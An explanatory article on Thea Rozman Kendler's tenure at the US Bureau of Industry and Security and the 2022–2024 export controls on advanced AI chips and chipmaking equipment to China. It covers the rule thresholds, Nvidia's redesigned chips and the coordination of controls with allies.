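# Thea Rozman Kendler and the US Chip Export Rules of 2022 to 2024

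## Who is Thea Kendler, and what does the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration do?

Thea Rozman Kendler is an American lawyer who served as US Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from December 2021 until the Biden administration ended in January 2025. The Assistant Secretary runs the office that writes US export rules for sensitive civilian technology and decides who gets a licence to export it. In October 2022, under Kendler, the office began to cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from much of the equipment for making them. Large AI models need many of these chips, and American companies design the best ones, so export rules became one of the US government's main ways to influence who can build advanced AI.

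### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Its head is an under secretary, who in these years was Alan Estevez, a former Pentagon official. Under him were two branches, Export Administration, which writes the rules and decides licence applications, and Export Enforcement, which investigates violations. Kendler ran Export Administration and Matthew Axelrod ran Export Enforcement, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Welcomes Bureau of Industry and Security Assistant Secretaries*.

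BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In the act, Congress favored controls that allies also adopt and said the US should act alone only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. Congress also ordered the bureau to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies", but progress was slow. In 2021 Senator Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that after three years the bureau's only step on foundational technologies had been a request for public comment.

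Under the bureau's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most ordinary goods don't need one, but jet engine technology does if it is going to China, and so do radiation-hardened chips going to Russia. Applicants usually succeed. In *Opening Remarks by Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration Thea Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told exporters in Massachusetts that BIS had approved about 90 percent of the applications from their state in 2021.

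Buying US exports is much harder for a buyer on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign companies and bodies to which exports need a licence. BIS lists a company when it judges the company's actions contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Freifeld (2021) explained for Reuters, in *Biden nominates Huawei prosecutor for key China export post*, that licences to supply a listed company are difficult to get. BIS listed Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 2019.

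A listed company can still buy from sellers outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule narrows that gap by extending US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad. In August 2020 BIS widened the rule for Huawei, so that a foreign-made chip could need a US licence if it was the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made on equipment that was itself such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere use some American equipment, so the US government could block a sale between two foreign companies.

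The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy jointly review applications to supply Huawei, as Kendler explained in written answers to senators (Brown and Kendler (2021), in *Questions for Ms. Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). In 2021 they considered applications case by case if the goods could support only older networks, such as 4G. Other applications faced a presumption of denial, meaning they would be refused unless there was a strong reason to approve them.

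When the departments disagree, the application goes first to an Operating Committee and then, if someone appeals, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which the Assistant Secretary chairs. A review board sits above that committee. In a 2024 speech, printed in edited form by the trade newsletter WTTL, Kendler said that Export Administration processed nearly 40,000 applications in 2023. The Operating Committee heard 614 of them, Kendler's committee reviewed 45, or roughly one in 900, and none went to the board. Those 45 may well have been the most important cases, but by volume, rulemaking was the larger power. The office published 45 rules that year and added 466 names to the Entity List.

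### From trade lawyer to prosecutor

Kendler has degrees from Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania's law school, and she studied Chinese at both and for a period in Beijing. She began working on export controls in September 2001, at the law firm Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld. She also worked on customs and anti-dumping cases there, according to the White House's *President Biden Announced Three Key Nominations* (2021). From 2004 to 2014 she was a lawyer in the BIS counsel's office, where she advised both halves of the bureau. In 2014 she moved to the Justice Department as a trial attorney in the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, which prosecutes export violations and economic espionage.

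The best-known case of those years was against Huawei. Prosecutors announced charges in early 2019 and later expanded them. They accused the company of deceiving banks about its business in Iran, stealing trade secrets from competitors, and running a racketeering conspiracy. Freifeld named Kendler among the lawyers in charge.

The prosecutors also charged Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, with misleading the bank HSBC about the Iranian business. Canadian authorities arrested Meng in 2018, and she fought extradition until 2021. Her case ended in a deal in which she went home to China, China freed two Canadians, and the United States dropped the charges (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*).

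Huawei itself did not stand trial until September 2026, almost five years after Kendler left the Justice Department. On 24 November 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei says it will appeal. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

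The verdict mostly vindicates Kendler. In *Opening Statement of Thea Dwosh Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2021) told senators she was particularly proud of charging Huawei with "operating as a criminal enterprise", stealing trade secrets and defrauding financial institutions. The jury accepted the last two charges but rejected the first, which Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, calls the most sweeping accusation in the case. That rejection matters less for export policy than it might seem. When Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it cited the Brooklyn prosecution, including the alleged dealings with Iran, and the convictions cover those dealings. That ground for the listing stands unless the appeal succeeds.

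Kendler also told the senators about an intelligence officer, whom she did not name, extradited for trying to steal secrets from an aviation company in Ohio. The officer was Yanjun Xu of China's Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* identifies the company as based in Cincinnati and describes Xu as the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. Xu recruited aviation experts to travel to China for what looked like academic exchanges. Kendler said their audiences were Chinese officials who wanted jet engine technology. VOA reported that Belgian authorities arrested Xu in April 2018, when he came to meet a company employee who was working with the FBI. A jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of attempted economic espionage, attempted theft of trade secrets and conspiracy, and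 a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Kendler concluded from this work that "our export controls work," as she told the Massachusetts exporters in January 2022, because people who cannot get American technology lawfully have to resort to illicit means. Another case in the same speech shows the limits of that reasoning. A Russian buyer wanted radiation-hardened chips, and an American company told him that export controls barred the shipment. According to the indictment, he and others then founded a Bulgarian firm to receive the chips and forward them to Russian customers. He allegedly used the same firm to obtain almost $2 million of American electronic components, also bound for Russia. The chip maker knew about the scheme and agreed to a civil penalty of just under $500,000. Such evasion is evidence that a control hinders buyers, but not that it stops them from getting the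 technology.

### Nomination and confirmation

President Biden announced Kendler's nomination on 28 July 2021, and the Senate Banking Committee held its hearing on 21 September. Toomey (2021), in *Opening Statement*, told the nominees that BIS could in effect "reshape the supply chains of entire industries". He wanted controls that served national security without unduly harming American companies. Kendler's answers to the written questions that followed give a fuller picture of her views than her hearing statement, though many are cautious and some simply quote the 2018 act.

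Kendler agreed that China's rise was among the greatest challenges to US security. She said she was deeply concerned about Chinese efforts to obtain American technology for military modernisation, and cited military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and military research and industry. If a civilian buyer may pass a chip to the army, a licensing officer learns little from knowing that the buyer is civilian. This is the basis of the argument for controlling whole classes of chips, whoever buys them.

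Kendler endorsed the act's preference for controls imposed jointly with allies. Where the established multilateral groups could not agree, she wanted BIS to work with smaller sets of like-minded countries, especially those that supply the technology in question. She reserved unilateral controls for cases where neither route could be effective. She also committed, with one-word answers of "Yes", to consult companies and to give them, except in extraordinary circumstances, a reasonable chance to comment on rules and adequate time to comply. The October 2022 chip rule tested both positions because the United States issued it alone and as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments.

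Toomey also raised an objection that chip companies and their supporters would later press. He wrote that tight unilateral controls on goods that only the United States makes can drive research and then production abroad. He cited machine tools, commercial space and thermal imaging, where strict American controls had contributed to strong foreign competition. Kendler replied by quoting a passage of the act about goods that are widely available from foreign sources. Controls on such goods fail because buyers already have another supplier, so the passage did not address Toomey's concern that controlling a unique good would create foreign suppliers. She added that unilateral controls should be tied to important security or foreign policy concerns, which is a test for when to use them but does not address their effect on the industry.

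Senator Tim Scott asked whether the foreign direct product rule had been effective against Huawei, and what benchmarks Kendler would set for dealing with military-civil fusion. She called the rule "an important tool" and offered no benchmarks. As a nominee outside the bureau, she was relying on public information and had reason to be careful, but the answers in Brown and Kendler contain no measure for judging later whether a control had worked.

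The Senate confirmed Kendler unanimously on 14 December 2021, and she took office on 20 December.

### Russia first

Five weeks later, in the Massachusetts speech, Kendler listed China's military-civil fusion programme as the first problem for export controls to address, and Russia as the second. Russia became the first priority after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March the Commerce Department's *Women's History Month*, an admiring in-house profile, called Kendler the policy leader steering "unprecedented" export controls on Russia. In the interview she described the work as a "massive fact gathering exercise" about individual transactions, and said that American companies had been contacting the bureau to offer help.

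In her 2024 speech, Kendler described how the United States and its allies coordinated their controls. Many of the existing dual-use controls came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier countries that adopts controls by consensus. Russia is a member and had obstructed new ones for two years. The United States, the European Commission, Japan and the United Kingdom therefore led a separate Global Export Control Coalition. Its members restricted some ordinary commercial goods as well as advanced technology. Ordinary commercial goods mostly fall into a residual category called EAR99, which covers items that are subject to the EAR but not individually listed. To identify the ones useful to Russia's military, the coalition used Harmonized System codes, the numbers customs offices use to classify traded goods.

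This was the approach Kendler had described to the Senate, with like-minded countries acting together where the formal group could not. It was probably easier to apply to Russia than to chips for China, because the allies were responding to a war in Europe and few of their companies depended on Russian customers the way chip and equipment makers depended on Chinese ones.

### The 2024 reorganisation

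By 2024 Export Administration had taken on much more work, and Kendler announced a new structure at the bureau's annual conference that year. She created two deputy posts. The deputy for Strategic Trade took charge of licensing, outreach and training. The deputy for Technology Security became responsible for studying trade data and foreign technology, assessing the defence industrial base, and identifying the emerging and foundational technologies that Congress had asked about in 2018. Matt Borman, a senior official in the office, became principal deputy above both. A new International Policy Office was to handle dealings with individual countries and small groups of allies.

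Kendler said the aim was to move BIS away from its "historic focus on export control regulations" and towards a wider assessment of technology and security together. She also said that the technology branch would formalise research into whether export controls were effective. Scott had asked for benchmarks in 2021, and about 18 months after the first chip rule the office was setting up a permanent unit for that kind of work.

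### After government

Kendler left when the administration changed. On 22 April 2025 the law firm Mayer Brown announced that she had joined its Washington office as a partner and co-head of its export controls and sanctions practice (Mayer Brown's *Former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler* (2025)). Aiysha Hussain, her senior policy adviser at BIS, joined at the same time. The firm credits Hussain with leading the development and drafting of AI technology regulations at BIS.

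Kendler has continued to comment on chip policy. She was quoted, along with other former officials, in an August 2025 press article about the legal questions raised by the US government taking a share of revenue from chip sales to China (Mayer Brown, *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025). In September 2026, Mayer Brown's profile *Thea Kendler* still listed her as a partner and co-leader of Sanctions & Export Controls, advising clients on compliance and investigations.

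## What did the October 2022 chip rule do, and what was Kendler's part in it?

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips, to parts for supercomputers, and to the equipment for making advanced chips domestically. It took effect in stages over two weeks. On 13 October, after chip shares had fallen for days and exporters had sent more than 100 written questions, BIS held a public briefing. It had announced Estevez and Kendler as the presenters (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The bureau later posted Kendler's remarks as *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), which goes through the rule part by part and differs from its text in a few places.

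### The reasons Kendler gave

Kendler first discussed military-civil fusion, then AI. She said AI could improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics. It could also be used in radar, signals intelligence, jamming and cognitive electronic warfare, in which systems adapt to an enemy's signals as they change. She was also concerned that China could use AI for facial recognition systems that support human rights abuses and for disinformation that weakens democratic governments.

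The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), puts more weight on weapons. Its background statement cites the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and doesn't mention disinformation. Its most specific evidence is a 2015 finding that China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors in two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which the US government believed were involved in nuclear explosive work. The statement also asserts that China's military is already using AI systems, but names no system or unit.

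### Factories, tools and people

Kendler next explained the licensing policy. Most applications would face a presumption of denial, but those for facilities in China owned by American or allied companies would be reviewed case by case. The rule is stricter on chips than that summary, because its explanation of the new item controls limits the exception to chipmaking equipment.

The factory controls applied to plants in China that could make any of three kinds of chip:

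- logic chips, which do the processing, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they use the newer non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

An exporter who knew that a plant made such chips needed a licence to send it anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary components. For some goods, an exporter needed a licence even without knowing what the plant made. A separate control covered certain advanced tools that, according to Kendler, only the United States produced.

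BIS also restricted goods that would help China develop its own chipmaking equipment. Kendler discussed this control again on 2 November in a talk to a committee that advises the bureau on information systems. The talk has the same title as the briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022). She said the control was meant for Chinese equipment companies. As written, though, it also applied to foreign equipment companies working in China, and licensing officers would have to decide which exports to approve. She also explained that each building counted as a separate factory, so if a company ran restricted and unrestricted production lines in one building, the controls covered the whole building.

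The limits on "US persons" took effect on 12 October. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They now needed a licence to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese chip plant, even if the equipment was foreign and otherwise outside US jurisdiction. BIS relied on its existing power to control US persons' support for weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons and that military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which ones would.

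This part of the rule had an immediate effect. By the day of the briefing, the trade outlet AJOT reported that three American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, were withdrawing employees from China's top memory chip maker. Kendler told the November committee that clerical work, such as arranging shipments or preparing financial records, generally did not need a licence.

### The chip test and the A100

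From 21 October, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached two thresholds at once. For the first, BIS multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. Later rules call this product total processing performance. Kendler described the threshold as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which is equivalent to 600 trillion at 8 bits. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes per second for the rate at which the chip could exchange data with chips other than ordinary memory.

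When asked which definition of AI the bureau had used, Kendler said the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI. This made the test easy to apply, since an exporter or a chip designer could tell from a product brochure whether the controls covered a chip.

NVIDIA's A100 chip was then widely used for training AI models. Its data sheet lists a speed of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and multiplying the trillions by the number of bits gives 4,992 in both cases. (The data sheet also lists speeds twice as high for a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, but the rule excludes those.) The A100's link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second. The chip therefore exceeded the processing limit by 4 percent and exactly met the data limit, which suggests that officials designed the test with the A100 in mind.

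In late August the government had already told Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell China the A100 and its more powerful successor, the H100. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the administration wanted to move before Chinese companies could get H100s. At the briefing Kendler would not comment on whether the bureau had sent such letters, but she confirmed that computer makers who had not received one could ship machines containing the restricted chips until 21 October.

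Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with a slower interconnect. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, any data rate below 600 gigabytes per second put it outside the test, even if its processing score stayed at 4,992. Each A800 could calculate as fast as an A100, but the slower link slowed the training of large models somewhat, because companies train them on many chips that constantly exchange results. The A800 stayed legal until October 2023, when BIS rewrote the test.

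### Supercomputers and the 28 entities

The rule defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Kendler told her audience that this meant "exascale supercomputers". An exascale machine performs 1,000 petaflops, so the threshold was a tenth of what she suggested. By Nvidia's peak figures, about 5,100 A100s would reach the threshold, so a large AI data centre could count as a supercomputer if it was compact enough.

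This control was based on how the goods would be used, so it could apply to chips that fell below the chip test. An exporter who knew that such chips were going into a Chinese supercomputer would still need a licence. The control's weakness was that it depended on what the exporter knew. Kendler advised sellers who had found a machine's speed but not its floor space to ask BIS for guidance.

BIS also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List. They included seven national supercomputing centres, the defence university behind the Tianhe machines, chip designers such as Phytium and Higon, and companies known for surveillance and speech technology, such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Many supercomputer parts are made abroad with American technology, so BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to sales of such parts to these 28 organisations.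 Two further versions of the rule covered advanced chips going to anyone in China and parts for any Chinese supercomputer. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by designing a powerful chip and having a Taiwanese factory make it.

### How narrow was the rule?

Kendler said BIS had "scoped these measures narrowly" to affect trade as little as possible. One concession was a temporary general licence, which ran from 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023. It let companies headquartered outside China and other restricted countries keep assembling, testing and distributing the controlled chips in China, provided the final customers were elsewhere. BIS also published a model certificate that suppliers could use to show whether a foreign-made product fell under US jurisdiction.

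The bureau's forecasts support her in one respect. They add up to about 1,685 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for advanced chips and the computers containing them. The total is only about 4 percent of the nearly 40,000 applications that Export Administration processed in 2023. But the number of applications is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because most would fail and many companies will therefore not apply. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the rule the most expansive export control action in decades. Both descriptions are defensible, because the rule covered few products but China could not easily replace them.

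Foreign chipmakers with plants in China also needed relief from the rule. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, the Commerce Department gave one-year licences to TSMC of Taiwan and to Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. The note also reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40 percent in November.

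The rule was also unilateral. Kendler acknowledged that controls work better when several countries adopt them, and said the bureau would propose its equipment limits to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023. That route was unpromising because Russia was obstructing new controls there. The White House was already negotiating directly with Japan and the Netherlands, the other main makers of chip equipment. Estevez said in October 2022 that the United States had been willing to go alone "as a down payment" while those talks continued. By the end of January 2023, both countries had agreed to adopt controls.

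### Security or economic advantage?

At the November meeting Kendler said that the rule was based on national security and foreign policy interests, "not economic considerations". If she meant that the government was not trying to enrich American companies, the evidence supports her. Nvidia lost sales of its best chips to China, and chip and equipment makers lobbied against the restrictions. Within the government, the economic departments were the most reluctant. A Carnegie Endowment study of Biden's China policy (2026) found that the Treasury was the most vocal of them. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology.

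The rule's aim is harder to fit to her description. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Kendler repeated this at the briefing and said that the new measures sought to accomplish it. A purely military aim would imply that some lead was large enough, but Sullivan set no such limit. Chips are also useful for almost everything, so a country that leads in them gains commercially.

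Officials had a security argument for the larger lead. According to Carnegie, they expected that China could soon match the computing power of advanced chips by combining many older ones. The technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy, also assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* likewise describes the controls as designed to degrade China's AI capabilities over time.

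That argument, however, concerns all of Chinese AI, which military-civil fusion connects to the army. On that reasoning, the policy works partly by holding back China's civilian industry and so harming its economy. Some officials also saw economic benefits for the United States. Carnegie reports that the administration expected the first countries to master AI to gain both economically and militarily. According to The Japan Times (2023), Biden presented the restrictions partly as a chance for American industry to become competitive again, while the Pentagon and the NSC were pursuing a form of arms control.

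Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, goes much further, telling The Wire China that the military explanation was "a nice lie" people in Washington had told themselves and that the controls were really about ordinary consumer and business uses of AI. Ball thinks the Chinese army will get the AI it wants whether or not American companies may sell a particular chip. That is a fair challenge to the policy's effectiveness, but it doesn't show that the officials of 2022 were insincere. Carnegie found that the Pentagon was worried about the Chinese army catching up, and that Biden sided with the NSC because he thought the United States should not supply technology that could endanger American lives. Kendler's phrase is right about the main motive but too strong as an account of what the rule was meant to achieve.

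China's government rejected the security explanation. It called the controls "technological bullying". President Xi Jinping objected to "politicizing and weaponizing economic and trade ties" when he met Biden in Bali on 14 November. A month later China brought a case at the World Trade Organization, alleging that the controls broke several trade agreements. Its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security.

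American officials replied that the controls were not a tool of economic pressure. Matthew Axelrod, Kendler's counterpart in Export Enforcement, said in 2025 that the United States had consistently made that case in response to Chinese claims. Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, instead told Carnegie that the United States was at last "pushing back in the tech war" that China had waged for decades. Chhabra may have been more candid, but he also conceded much of what Beijing alleged about the scope of the contest.

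### Who decided, drafted and signed?

The 2022 rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, carries Kendler's signature as Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. She was also the first official to explain it in public after its release, according to AJOT. Estevez followed two weeks later at a think tank event, recorded in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Kendler's signature shows that she issued the rule on the department's behalf, but it is weak evidence that she thought of it.

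The China policy was older than Kendler's tenure and had come from the White House. According to Carnegie, the NSC's technology staff settled on their approach by the summer of 2021, in a strategy paper that the NSC's committee of senior officials approved. An initial plan for the controls was ready by late 2021, and Kendler took office only that December. The Wire China reports that at a Christmas party around then, Sullivan asked why the United States should not use the foreign direct product rule against Russia, since it was already planning to use it against China.

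In both accounts, Chhabra had the leading role. He and Jason Matheny, who oversaw technology policy at the White House, had both come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had argued for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Matheny had been its director. Chris McGuire, who had been research director of a congressional commission on AI, worked with Chhabra to find the points in the supply chain where the United States had most control. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, but arguments about how far to go continued until the autumn. China's military exercises after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August made officials more willing to act.

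Carnegie places the Commerce Department on the cautious side of those arguments and says Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared the Treasury's more liberal view. Neither account reports what Kendler argued. She signed the rule and defended it publicly, but this does not show whether she wanted it or was carrying out a decision that others had made.

Kendler's office had to turn the policy into a regulation. That makes her responsible for the drafting but does not show which passages or numbers were hers. The notice lists Eileen Albanese, who headed the bureau's office for national security controls, as the contact for questions on licence requirements. The Wire China's account does not mention Matthew Borman, then Kendler's deputy. Under the rule, only the holder of his post, Deputy Assistant Secretary, or someone acting at that official's direction, could notify a company individually that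 it needed a licence under the new supercomputer and factory controls. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury controls the Entity List, and its member agencies approved the changes for the 28 organisations.

BIS issued the rule before taking public comments, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says BIS also wanted to keep buyers from stockpiling.

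The same division of power shaped the 2023 rewrite of the rule. The Wire China reports that officials argued for months over which chips China could still buy. Commerce, under Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the other three departments refused, so Commerce lost the argument over the most important number in the regulation it issued. Officials outside Commerce, including Michael Horowitz of the Defense Department, also worked on the last big chip rule of the Biden years, which covered sales worldwide.

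Kendler has described the work as a joint effort. "We did the best we could with the information we had," she told The Wire China in 2025, adding that the information kept changing and the rules needed constant updates. Her own contribution is clearest in the weeks after 7 October 2022, when she told exporters what the rule meant, which buildings it covered and which employees had to stop work.

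## How and why were the rules rewritten in 2023 and 2024, and what remains of them?

Chinese companies could get around the October 2022 rule by buying chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just outside the test, or by buying or using restricted chips outside China. On 17 October 2023 BIS released new rules to deal with both workarounds.

The redesigned chips exposed a serious gap in the 2022 rules. In the new chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips outside the 2022 test "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". These included the A800 and the H800, which Nvidia had made in the same way from its more powerful H100. The H800 scored 15,832 for processing, more than three times the limit of 4,800, but it was still legal to export because its link to other chips was slower.

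The bureau also cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using foreign data centres that contained them. It worried about diversion through third countries, especially those with AI business and research ties to China.

### The new chip test

BIS dropped the condition on data transfer, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained, so slowing a chip's links no longer helped. It kept the 2022 processing score (trillions of operations per second times bit length), now under the name total processing performance, and added a second measure:

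- performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the applicable area includes only processing dies made with the newer non-planar transistors.

The density measure was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together.

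BIS used the two measures to sort data-centre chips into tiers. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The second tier covered chips with densities below 5.92 that scored either at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these to China after notifying BIS.

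A density of 5.92 is about that of a chip that scores 4,800 and is roughly the size of an A100 or H100. Several small chips above that density could therefore match the score of a restricted chip with the same total area.

Three Nvidia chips show how the test worked. The speeds are Nvidia's figures, again without the zero-skipping shortcut.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | Total processing performance | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
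|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence needed |
| L4 | 242 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Licence needed |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside both tiers |

The A800's processing score alone was high enough to restrict it. The L4, a small chip for running AI models and processing video, scored far below 4,800 but exceeded the density limit. After the new rule came out, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, using the same silicon as the H100 with much of its processing capacity disabled. Disabled circuits still count towards the chip's area, so reducing the score also reduced the density.

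The H20's score was within 1.5 percent of 2,400, the practical ceiling for single-die chips. A chip scoring just under 2,400 needed about 750 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. A chip scoring above 2,400 needed more than 1,500 square millimetres to escape both tiers, and standard chipmaking machines cannot print a single die larger than about 858.

In December 2023, Kendler told a House subcommittee that the density threshold was meant to "preempt future workarounds" (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2023). It largely worked for training large models, since the H20 had only 15 percent of the H800's processing score. But the test did not measure how fast a chip reads its own memory, and the H20 was faster at this than the H100, at 4 terabytes per second against about 3.4. Memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can produce text, so the H20 was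 well suited to running models.

Commerce Secretary Raimondo warned chip companies in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip to get around the export limits and still enable AI, she would control it the next day. The H20 did not require an export licence until April 2025, after she and Kendler had left office.

### Notification, subsidiaries and third countries

Exporters of second-tier chips had to notify BIS before the first shipment under a purchase order. BIS and the other departments then had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a licence. The exception did not cover military buyers. BIS left most gaming chips out of the controls, but exporters also had to notify it before sending the most powerful ones, with scores of 4,800 or more, to China. Kendler told the subcommittee that the notices would help officials understand potential workarounds. The H20, the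 most important workaround, fell below the second tier, so Nvidia did not have to report its sales.

BIS extended the chip licence requirement from China and Macau to the countries it lists for national security, missile technology or arms embargo reasons, except some close partners. The countries added included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Applications for countries under US arms embargoes, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Applications for the others had a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country.

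Second, BIS applied that headquarters test everywhere else. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, now needed a licence for the same chips as its parent, but a Singaporean company did not, even if it planned to rent the chips' computing power to Chinese customers. BIS knew of this gap and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules, including a duty to check who their customers were, but it did not close the gap while Kendler was in office.

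A companion rule covered chipmaking equipment. Kendler said it substantially expanded the list of "chokepoint equipment", refined the limits on US persons and extended the licence requirements to 22 arms-embargoed countries besides China. BIS also added the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List.

Kendler told the House that the updates were targeted adjustments, not "new rules or policy objectives". The objective was indeed unchanged, but her description understates the change in scope. BIS stated in the chip rule that the new thresholds "expand the scope of control", and dozens of countries came under the chip requirement for the first time.

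The rewrite also shows how far BIS kept Kendler's promises to consult industry. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them under 78 topics. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and another said BIS had not seemed ready to explain it. BIS rejected the first complaint but simplified the chip test. It replaced a catch-all phrase that exporters found unworkable with a list of nine product categories, and it gave companies 30 days before most of the changes took effect.

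BIS refused to give companies much more time. It argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Nvidia, the company most affected, did not even get the 30 days, because the government told it on 23 October 2023 that the requirement for its data-centre chips applied immediately.

Kendler presented the changes at a public briefing on 6 November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security posted a recording. In the edited remarks that WTTL printed, she said the controls focused on "critical building block technologies" for the supercomputing capacity China wanted.

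### Winning over the allies

BIS could decide alone which Nvidia chips to control, but Chinese factories also bought equipment from Japan and the Netherlands. Kendler told the Senate Banking Committee in May 2023 that export controls "can only be effective when other technology producers implement comparable controls" (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2023). If buyers can get the goods elsewhere, she said, controls by one country are like "damming half the river", a phrase she credited to Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS.

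The United States imposed its controls before the Netherlands and Japan did. Clete Willems, a partner at Kendler's former law firm, Akin Gump, told a House hearing in February 2023 that the 2022 rule had many positive elements but that the government should have coordinated it better with allies, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*. He said that right after the rule's release, Dutch and Japanese companies suggested it would help their business in China, while American companies expected substantial harm.

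Willems welcomed the news that the two governments had agreed to act but warned that it might be "a Pyrrhic victory". He wanted to know whether they would copy three features of the American rule: the limits on what individuals may do, the control on any item going to an advanced chip plant, and the restrictions on re-export from third countries. Without the limits on individuals, he said, Chinese companies could hire away Dutch and Japanese experts.

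Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September and covered some deposition equipment and the more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for these machines. Neither government named China. Both required licences for listed equipment but did not adopt the American limits on individuals or the broad American control on supplies to advanced plants.

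Willems was therefore right that the allies would not fully match the American controls. They did control some of the most important machines, which Washington could not easily have done alone. But the Japanese controls began nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven. By the bureau's reasoning about a six-month delay, that gave Chinese factories ample time to stockpile.

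BIS used American jurisdiction to narrow the remaining gap. Its October 2023 equipment rule covered two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i, if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese plants. The rule exempted machines that the exporting country itself controlled. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licenses for both models.

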